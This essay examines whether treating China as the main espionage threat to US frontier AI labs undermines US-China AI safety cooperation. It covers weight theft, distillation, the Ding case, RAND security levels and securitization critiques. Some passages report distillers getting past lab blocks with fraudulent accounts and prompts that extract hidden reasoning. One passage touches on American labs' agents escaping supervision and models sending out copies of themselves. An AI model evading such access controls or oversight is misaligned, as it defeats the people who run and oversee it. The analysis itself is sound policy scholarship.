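# Does Treating China as an Espionage Threat Undermine AI Safety Cooperation?

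## Lab security, AI safety cooperation and the question between them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are American or American-owned, and they hold files and know-how that competitors and foreign governments would like to have. Lab security is the set of measures that protect these from theft. Many Americans who call for stronger lab security name China as the main threat, a practice known as adversary framing.

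AI safety cooperation responds to a different worry, that an advanced model could do great harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control, and that the harm might spread across borders. Supporters therefore want American and Chinese researchers and officials to exchange safety research, test models together and warn each other of accidents. A person can consistently want both lab security and this cooperation. Whether pursuing security damages cooperation depends a good deal on what a thief could take and which kind of cooperation is at stake.

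### What a thief could take

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who copies the file and has suitable computers can run the model, or train it further for purposes its developer would refuse. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a thief with the weights needs no further research to get value from them.

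Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models with the same computing power. They may concern a model's basic design, the cleaning of its training data, or steps after the main training run, such as using people's ratings of a model's answers to improve later ones. The RAND researchers, who prefer the term "algorithmic insights", also include tricks for running a finished model cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, stealing a full year's advances would help a thief roughly as much as tripling their supply of chips.

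The gain would also carry over to later generations of models, whereas stolen weights give the thief only one model. But a training recipe is of little use without the chips and engineers to apply it. A recipe is harder to guard than a file of weights. Experts at RAND's workshop observed that some of the field's most important ideas are compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

Distillation requires no leak, because a developer sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The practice is common, and Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done some of it with OpenAI's models. The scale and concealment of Chinese labs' distillation alarmed Washington. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese labs held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about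 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of those exchanges and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for only 150,000.

Of these three kinds of loss, only stealing weights or algorithmic secrets is espionage in the strict sense, because the thief obtains something the lab has kept secret. American law makes a similar distinction. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it draws economic value from not being generally known. Weights and unpublished training methods qualify if the lab guards them. The definition is a poor fit for ordinary chatbot answers, since the lab sells them to anyone with an account, and Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim against distillation is very unlikely to succeed.

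False accounts could count as misrepresentation, which the statute lists among the "improper means" of acquiring a secret, but that helps a prosecutor only if the thing acquired was a secret. Sokhansanj thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, fits better when a distiller gets around a lab's attempts to cut off access.

This argument has one weakness. In July 2026, Sokhansanj acknowledged that the case would change if distillers were obtaining a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they were. Two months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that six Chinese companies' tactics included extracting reasoning. If the agencies meant reasoning that the American labs had withheld from customers, part of the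 campaign comes closer to taking secrets.

The legal meaning of espionage is narrower still, because it requires a link to a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Ding had copied more than two thousand pages about the chips, network cards and software inside Google's AI supercomputers, and had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand. According to Reuters's *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the thefts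 would benefit China's government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network.

So the case that prosecutors announced as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage is, for now, a case of theft. Public language is looser than the law. When the White House accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in April 2026, the Axios headline, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), attributed the companies' actions to China and described model outputs as secrets. The three agencies were more careful in September. They described distillation as a legitimate technique, called only the six companies' use of it "malicious", and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which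 is a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

### What cooperation covers

"Cooperation" is at least as broad a term as "theft". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) divides it into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and then pursue them separately. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses without setting up any joint effort. In collaboration, parties do the work jointly, as in the paper's example of a testing exercise run by the American and British AI safety institutes.

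The United States and China have done some coordination and some collaboration. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is coordination, because each government keeps the promise by itself. Collaboration has mostly been between researchers. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and that China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner since 2017. Some of this joint work is on safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

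Joint testing is the form of cooperation that comes closest to developers' secrets. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. Verification is the narrower task of checking a claim. For example, an evaluator might try to discover what data went into a model, while a verifier would confirm or refute the developer's statement that a given dataset was used. An evaluator may learn things that the developer would rather keep private, and Bucknall and colleagues focus on how much that risk varies across areas of safety research.

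An incident channel is an agreed way for one government to warn another of a serious AI accident. It involves no joint research, but both sides must first decide what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, and who tells whom what. A government that uses the channel also admits that something has gone wrong in one of its labs, which reveals a little about what the lab was doing.

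Who is talking also matters. Diplomats call talks between governments track 1. Officials there can commit their states, so a meeting or its cancellation carries political meaning of its own. Track 2 covers unofficial talks among scholars, former officials and company staff, who cannot bind anyone but can try out ideas that a minister could not be seen to entertain. The American and Chinese governments held a track 1 dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Western and Chinese scientists, are track 2. Participants at their Venice meeting singled out verification as a subject for joint research. Bucknall and colleagues found that the two governments cooperate much less than their academics or companies do. Suspicion could therefore badly damage one track while barely affecting the other.

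### What could do the damage

Calls to "secure the labs against China" combine protective measures, the words used to justify them, and wider policies that tend to accompany them. Each could harm cooperation on its own.

The RAND researchers describe five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets. The lowest two consist of basic security practices that most companies with sensitive techniques could adopt quickly, and they seem unlikely to disrupt a safety workshop. The top two include isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A scientist under those rules would struggle to attend a meeting in Beijing, even if the lab had never mentioned China.

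The same security measures can be described in different ways. RAND's levels correspond to grades of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and a lab can apply them without naming a country. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 chapter of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for many of the same measures but presents them chiefly as a way to keep the technology from the Chinese Communist Party, though it also warns of Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists. Aschenbrenner argues that a well-guarded American lead would allow time to make AI safe. Wording can also have an effect when no security measure is involved. The White House, for example, made its accusation in April 2026 as President Trump was preparing to visit Beijing.

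The wider policies include export controls on advanced chips, visa rules that decide which researchers may enter the country, and bans on using American models from China. These policies don't secure the labs themselves, but people often defend them with the same account of Chinese theft. Some directly affect research exchange, since academics may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and their research against lists of controlled technology. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a 2026 essay in favour of sanctions, recommends that the Commerce Department put DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. It also proposes a narrow exemption for AI safety dialogues so that the listing doesn't accidentally cut them off. An advocate of sanctions saw a need for this exemption,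 which is a good reason to take the danger to safety dialogues seriously.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the rhetoric harms cooperation, labs can keep all their security measures and change how they talk about China. If the policies harm it, exemptions may be enough. Harm from the security measures themselves would be the hardest to repair, because reducing it would mean reducing security.

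Damage could reach cooperation in four ways:

- Scientists and officials on each side may trust the other side less, and so share less or doubt what they receive.
- Politicians and executives may pay a higher price at home for talking to a country that they have publicly called a thief.
- Rules may forbid an exchange, or leave its legality so unclear that careful people stay away.
- Secrecy may hide what a lab is doing, so that the rival government assumes the worst and hurries its own programme.

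Each of these would leave different traces.

| Possible damage | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower trust | Participants withdraw, or withhold data they used to share, and give the accusations as their reason | Exchange goes on at the same depth after the accusations, or was just as guarded before them |
| Higher political cost | Officials cancel or downgrade meetings after a public accusation; legislators attack those who attend | Leaders who make the accusations meet their counterparts anyway and suffer nothing for it |
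| Rules that forbid exchange | Lawyers or agencies stop particular projects; joint work falls in fields that a rule covers and holds up in neighbouring ones | Joint work falls equally where no rule applies; exemptions exist and nobody uses them |
| Secrecy that breeds fear | Planners cite what they cannot see as a reason to speed up or to refuse limits | The rival speeds up for commercial reasons, or already learns enough from published models and papers |

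Even good evidence of this kind needs careful interpretation, because rivalry between the two countries could cause both the harsh words and the limited cooperation. Talks that fail after an accusation may already have been failing. Useful comparisons hold the rivalry roughly constant and change one thing, such as a rule that covers one field of research but not a neighboring one, or a security measure that a lab introduces without mentioning China. Each case should be compared with the cooperation that would otherwise have taken place. Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, a month after the accusation, which is slight evidence that such words don't make meetings impossible. His visit doesn't show whether the two sides would have agreed on more without them. The co-authorship figures in Bucknall and colleagues' study are even weaker evidence, because they leave out the incomplete data for 2023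 and 2024 and so stop before the campaign for lab security intensified.

Lab security could also help cooperation. A lab that fears its weights will be stolen has a reason to refuse outside testing of its models, and better security could make it more willing to let outsiders test them. Bucknall and colleagues list common standards for protecting weights as an area where rivals might cooperate, provided that each keeps the details of its own defences secret. If security often helps in these ways, cooperation would require some lab security, and the case against adversary framing would have to rest on the language and policies alone.

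## The safety argument for guarding AI labs against China

Aschenbrenner's claim that a well-guarded American lead buys time for safety rests on a longer argument in the 2024 chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The chapter looks ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can, and to the superintelligence that might follow. Written out as premises, the argument is:

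1. If China stole a leading American lab's weights or algorithmic secrets, most of the American lead would disappear.
2. A lead gives the leader time, and the leader would spend that time on making its models safe.
3. China is the state most able and most willing to steal.
4. Only defences built to stop a state would stop China.

Anyone who accepts all four premises and cares about safety should want those defences soon. The second premise is especially important to the safety case, because someone who cares only about American power could want the defences without accepting it.

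### What a theft would cost the leader

Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that stealing the weights of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, would do China little good without the methods used to build it. The fear was that China would steal a later model that could do AI research by itself. Many copies of such a model could design a better one, which could then design an even better one, a process that writers on AI call an intelligence explosion. If China copied the weights just before this began, it could start the same process immediately, however far behind it had been.

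Aschenbrenner expects labs to need far more chips to run such models than to train them, so a country that stole one but lacked enough chips would get only part of the benefit. But he argues that China may be able to build data centres and power supplies faster than the United States can, in which case a theft that only gave the two countries equal models could put China ahead.

The chapter, too, treats a year of algorithmic advances as equivalent to having about three times as many chips. Two years of unpublished methods would then be equivalent to about ten times as many, and four years to about a hundred times. Aschenbrenner estimates that American export controls make computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs, so a single year of leaked methods would offset that added expense.

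The chapter also forecast that, without better security, the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in 2026, and public evidence can't settle whether the leak happened. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts on AI and security. Many of the national security experts among them said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders might therefore not notice a successful theft, or might mistake its results for good Chinese engineering.

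Aschenbrenner gives a more concrete example from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor. A German physicist then got the same measurement wrong, had no published figure to check it against, and the German programme turned to heavy water. The example shows that withholding one result can matter a great deal. But Fermi only had to avoid publishing, which is much easier than keeping out spies.

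### Would labs spend the lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would let the leading country take an extra six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion for research on keeping its models under control, or use those models to develop defences against new weapons. If the lead were only one or two months, he argues, both countries would race, and each would have reason to skip precautions for fear that the other already had.

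The chapter describes what a leader could do, but it gives no example of a lab that slowed down because it was ahead, and its description of the labs suggests that they wouldn't. It criticises them for putting commercial interests ahead of security whenever the two conflict. The reason it gives is that a measure that slows one lab by 10 per cent may hurt that lab against its competitors, even if the country would gain if every lab accepted the delay. Safety work creates the same problem, because a lab that spends six months on it loses six months to any competitor that doesn't.

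A leading American lab's nearest competitor is usually another American lab. Suppose a lab is twelve months ahead of the best Chinese company and one month ahead of an American rival. If nobody else will wait, it can delay by only one month without losing its lead, however well it guards its weights. Its smallest lead over any rival that would carry on sets the limit, and security against China increases only its lead over Chinese companies. To use the other eleven months, the American labs would have to slow down together, whether under a law, by a deal among themselves or inside a single government project.

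Security still matters under this view, because if China could catch up at any moment by copying a model's weights, American labs that agreed to wait would have no lead to use for safety work. A lead gives labs time for that work but doesn't ensure that they do it.

### What the known cases show about China

The case that China is able to steal from AI labs is strong but rests partly on imprecise numbers. RAND cites the FBI director's testimony to the House subcommittee that funds the FBI, in which he implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. RAND also lists Operation Aurora, a phishing campaign that compromised trade secrets at Google and other American companies. Google said in 2010 that the campaign had come from China. Other states are capable too. RAND reports estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on hacking, and RAND doesn't rank countries by how likely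 they are to steal from an AI lab.

Linwei Ding's theft from Google shows that stealing AI secrets can take little skill. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding pasted data from Google's files into Apple Notes on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he took more than 500 files between May 2022 and May 2023. While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese company and founded another, which planned to train large models.

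When Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, he saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports. The evidence "merely suggested" an intent to make money off that government. The ruling also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

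Each of the seven surviving theft counts carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one year less a day. The State Department took a more serious view and sanctioned five Chinese entities in October (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The case is good evidence that an employee could steal from a frontier lab for a year without anyone stopping it, but it does little to show that China's government was behind the theft. The stolen material included designs for training infrastructure, which are valuable but are not a finished model.

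There is far more evidence of distillation. In the advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against four American model families since late 2024, and that Z.AI had drawn billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot used 18 American models.

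According to the advisory, the companies spread requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and their systems switched to another route when a lab blocked one. The advisory also describes prompts that asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to recover steps the lab had hidden. But a model can invent a plausible account after the fact, so it's hard to know how much of the real reasoning the companies obtained.

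China rejected the allegations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Mao also called for more cooperation on AI, shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

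The exchange reflects a dispute over how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The agencies call it "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They add that the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training cost excludes the cost of the data it gained through distillation. Just Security makes the more modest claim that Chinese efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

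In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic's count fits the modest claim better, since very few of the exchanges Anthropic traced came from DeepSeek. But DeepSeek may have taken much more from other labs. A proper test would train the same model with and without the distilled answers, and outsiders don't have the data to run one.

American officials have also made claims that fit poorly with the argument for tighter security at the labs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time, Axios reported. If they are right, distillation lets Chinese companies follow closely but leaves the Americans ahead. Otherwise, Chinese companies are eroding the American lead by using a product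 that the labs sell, and protecting the model weights will not stop them.

RAND lists distillation among its 38 ways of attacking a model, and recommends limiting how many questions one set of credentials may ask. Distillers could get around that limit by using thousands of false accounts. The three agencies suggest that labs could subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. If a lab mistook a Chinese safety researcher for a distiller, the researcher would be studying false results.

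The cases show that some Chinese companies copy American models on a large scale and that an engineer who planned to do business in China stole from Google. None involves the Chinese state breaking into a frontier lab. Such operations rarely come to light, so the lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Still, the third premise rests more on China's general record of espionage than on anything known to have happened to AI models.

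### What it would take to stop a state

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the field's common scale for lab security. The scale's five levels, SL1 to SL5, concern the security of model weights, and each includes everything in the levels below it. RAND later adapted it for algorithmic secrets.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
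| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying weights difficult, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
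| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The higher levels, for example, limit how fast data can leave. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. If the hardware lets out no more than one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte takes over eleven days, which gives defenders time to notice. An algorithmic secret fits in a few lines, so the limit doesn't protect it. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

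In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the equipment didn't exist, and building it would probably take help from the national security agencies. That same year, Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4.

In 2025 the labs were probably still several years from reaching SL5, and later documents describe work that has barely started. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns SL5 into requirements for AI data centres, is a first revision. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that some of the strictest measures for protecting algorithmic secrets might need government support and years of preparation.

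Whether China makes all this security necessary depends on how hard it tries to steal from the labs. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Beijing had not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and that private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage. Wall Street trading firms, for example, keep secrets that a competitor could learn in an hour's conversation. Ding was an insider, and SL3 addresses that kind of theft. A lab could have made his theft much harder without air-gapping any buildings. So the fourth premise overstates how much security the known thefts call for.

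RAND's security levels may understate what it would take to stop a determined state. RAND's experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal AGI weights from any private company if it made the theft its top priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the odds below 10 percent.

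Strict security would also use up some of the time it gained. Several of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Much safety research consists of running experiments on the newest model to see how it misbehaves, and a researcher who must wait for permission, or can't take the results out of the building, will do less of it. Aschenbrenner replies that American research at 90 per cent of its speed is better than research that China steals at once. That is a good answer if all the labs' work slows equally. If safety teams slow down more than the others, the labs keep their lead but it does less for safety.

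### Danger from the labs' own models

The gravest known losses of control over AI in 2026 involved American labs' own agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. These agents caused trouble without being stolen, so even a perfect defence against Chinese spies, whom the argument so far treats as the main danger, would not have stopped them.

Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this objection by calling security the first line of defence against uncontrolled AI as well, since a lab could build and test a dangerous model on computers with no outside connection. Some measures protect against both spies and uncontrolled AI. Hardware that stops a spy from taking the weights out would also stop a model from sending out a copy of itself, and requiring several people to approve sensitive access gives them a chance to catch a spy or a model seeking it.

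But an agent with permission to browse the web and run code can do harm without moving its weights. Even SL5 exempts models in production use from complete isolation, because customers have to reach them. Restricting and monitoring what agents do is a separate task from protecting their weights.

The incidents also count against the second premise, because they occurred while American labs were ahead of their Chinese rivals. A defender of the argument can answer that the most capable models will always fail first at the leading labs, and that a closer race might have led to worse incidents. Both points are fair, but neither provides an example of a lead over China making a lab more careful.

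### Why restraint needs security

People who want cooperation with China have their own reason to care about lab security, and most of these objections don't undermine it. Suppose a lab trains a model, finds that it can't control it, and decides to stop. If a thief can copy the weights from the lab's servers, somebody else may carry on from the point at which the lab thought continuing was too dangerous. The lab's managers know this, so they have a reason not to stop. Aschenbrenner describes a related dilemma, in which a lab without adequate security would have to either press ahead and hand its model to China or wait for better defences and risk its lead.

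An agreement between governments has the same weakness. Suppose the United States and China both promised not to train models beyond a certain capability until they knew how to control them. A large training run uses many chips and a lot of electricity, so an inspector might detect one. A government that wanted to cheat could avoid that risk by stealing a model that another country's lab had trained. North Korea or a criminal group could also ruin the agreement through theft, since neither would have promised anything. Good security removes the easiest way to cheat and so gives each side more reason to rely on the other's promise.

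This reasoning supports less than the original argument does. Even if a lab is secure, a rival would need some form of verification to know that it has stopped. Security also wouldn't help with models whose developers publish the weights, since, as RAND points out, guarding one copy is pointless once everyone can download another. An agreement would have to cover publication too.

The safety argument also isn't specific to China. A lab that plans to pause needs protection from anyone who would continue in its place, including other American companies. The American government would have reason to want Chinese labs well guarded too, because a dangerous model stolen from Hangzhou could end a pause as easily as one stolen from San Francisco.

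## What changes when China is named as the main threat

A lab that plans to pause needs protection from every capable thief, so its managers could ask for strong defences without mentioning China. Many advocates of lab security still name China, and their critics think that naming it has effects separate from those of the defences.

Scholars of international relations use the term securitization when somebody with authority, such as a president or a respected expert, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value. If the audience agrees, it will accept measures it would normally reject. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) finds this pattern in American talk of an AI cold war, which treats China as a threat large enough to justify exceptional measures. The US Commerce Department took such a measure in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic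 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. It cited only undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A securitized threat can still be real. Covid-19 killed millions, and governments still had to persuade the public that it justified lockdowns.

### A threat to one nation or to everyone

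In his 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, the political scientist Nathan Sears studied dangers that could threaten the whole human species, including nuclear and biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. Some people presented each danger as a threat to humanity that called for shared rules and mutual restraint, while others presented it as a matter of national survival that called for military strength and a lead over rivals. Sears found that where the world failed to act, the national survival view had usually prevailed among the great powers.

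One of Sears's cases is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. The United States proposed a plan in 1946, but the Soviet Union wouldn't give up building a bomb while the Americans kept theirs. Each government came to fear losing an arms race more than it feared the weapons themselves. Sears also counts some successes that were at least partial, including action on the ozone hole and on the spread of nuclear weapons.

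With so few cases, it's hard to tell whether the framing prevented agreement. Governments that already fear each other will probably describe a new weapon in national terms and fail to agree about it, even if the description has no effect. The successes are also evidence against a strict reading of Sears. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, while each regarded the other as its main enemy.

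### How a warning could help start a race

Soon after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in 2024, a critic used Sears's work against it. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology doesn't settle whether people see advanced AI as a threat to one country or to humanity. What influential people say about it helps to decide.
2. Aschenbrenner presents it as a matter of American survival, with China as the threat.
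3. A government that thinks its survival depends on being ahead won't slow down, even when it has a lead.
4. Governments in that position won't trust each other enough to pause or to build the technology jointly.
5. So the warning helps to produce the race that it describes.

The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity". Word counts are a crude measure of his priorities, since Aschenbrenner also writes at length about keeping AI under control. But the scenario that worried him most was China stealing the weights just before an intelligence explosion, and the critic fairly points out that Aschenbrenner could have chosen the explosion itself.

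History gives some support to the claim that a leading government won't slow down. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War American officials based policy on a "missile gap" that did not exist. These cases are a problem for anyone who hopes to use a lead to slow down and work on safety. Advocates of this plan would have to convince the government that superiority is essential to survival, and then, perhaps only a few years later, convince the same government that it could safely wait.

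The critique's weak point is how much influence one writer's description can have. People were talking about a race long before 2024. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 warning by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh that such talk was risky whether or not anyone was racing. Aschenbrenner joined many others who were already describing a race, and the critique applies better to the group than to him alone.

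Another critic, writing after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, thought it was probably too late to stop governments from treating AI as a security matter, but wanted them to define the threat more precisely. For instance, publishing the weights of a dangerous model might be a threat, but most progress in AI was not. Americans had reacted to R1 by focusing on DeepSeek's nationality, but it mattered more that anyone could download the model. A rule against publishing dangerous weights would also bind American developers, and Beijing could accept it more easily than a rule against Chinese AI.

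Neither critic opposed lab security. According to the 2024 critique, governments could improve cybersecurity and limit the spread of model weights through ordinary politics, without invoking national survival.

### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies AI risk, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Decisive advantage means a lead in AI so large that its holder could permanently dominate other countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his main argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that almost everyone who promotes the strong version of this story is in the West. Many of them stand to profit from it. He says the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that China may feel compelled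 to start racing if the story takes hold, even if it isn't racing now.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke set out much of the evidence in The Wire China in 2025. Most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, the country's leaders had not made it a national goal, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. The government was focused on getting businesses to use AI.

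Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the view that China is not running a serious state project to build AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 does mention AGI, but says only that the country will explore its "development paths". The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require. Chinese companies also have far less money than American ones. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The article isn't independent confirmation, however, because it draws on a paper that its writer is producing with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

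The companies' aims are more ambitious than the government's. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote in September that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu meant competition between companies, which would end his career whether or not he took part. But he also wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He is only one researcher, but distrust of the leading American company is part of why he thinks others should have frontier models too.

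On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that the Chinese state is not racing the United States for dominance in AI. However, published plans wouldn't reveal a secret programme, and a government can change its aims quickly. If he is right, Americans have less reason to hurry, but they still have nearly as much reason to guard their labs, because a company might steal a model simply to catch up cheaply.

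### What the warning does in Washington

Companies have invoked China for years, often to avoid regulation, according to an investigation by Transformer. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

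OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and refer to it in every proposal. The company gave competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, increase government use of AI and loosen copyright limits on training data. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had used the argument as early as 2017. He told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money, but one official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

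Politicians in both parties talk about beating China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

This is good evidence that companies think the argument works, but weaker evidence that it decided anything, because legislators had other reasons to oppose these rules, including cost and a general dislike of regulation. The argument can also be used to justify both selling chips to China and withholding them, so it gives governments little guidance on how to keep AI safe. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and David Sacks,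 as White House AI adviser, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips.

The language also makes it politically riskier to talk to Chinese experts. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

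Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined in, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Yet within days there were reports that he might lead official AI talks with China, and by September he was leading them. Perhaps a hawkish official can meet the Chinese at less political risk than a senator who wants regulation. If so, the risk falls mainly on unofficial contacts and on politicians outside the administration, who often propose the most ambitious cooperation.

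Safety advocates in China may also find it harder to make their case. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when Washington published the Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said that this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is a single, second-hand remark, but the mechanism is plausible, because restraint is harder to recommend when a rival has announced that it means to win.

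### Replies in defence of naming China

The simplest reply to the critics is that the threat may be real whatever anyone calls it. He and Heeks, who reviewed 62 academic publications as well as policy documents, report several reasons for treating AI as a security matter: it has both civilian and military uses, it is hard to contain within borders, and armed forces are investing heavily in it. Securitization theory explains how people come to accept a threat, but it doesn't measure the threat itself. Whether this one is exaggerated depends on evidence about theft and Chinese aims.

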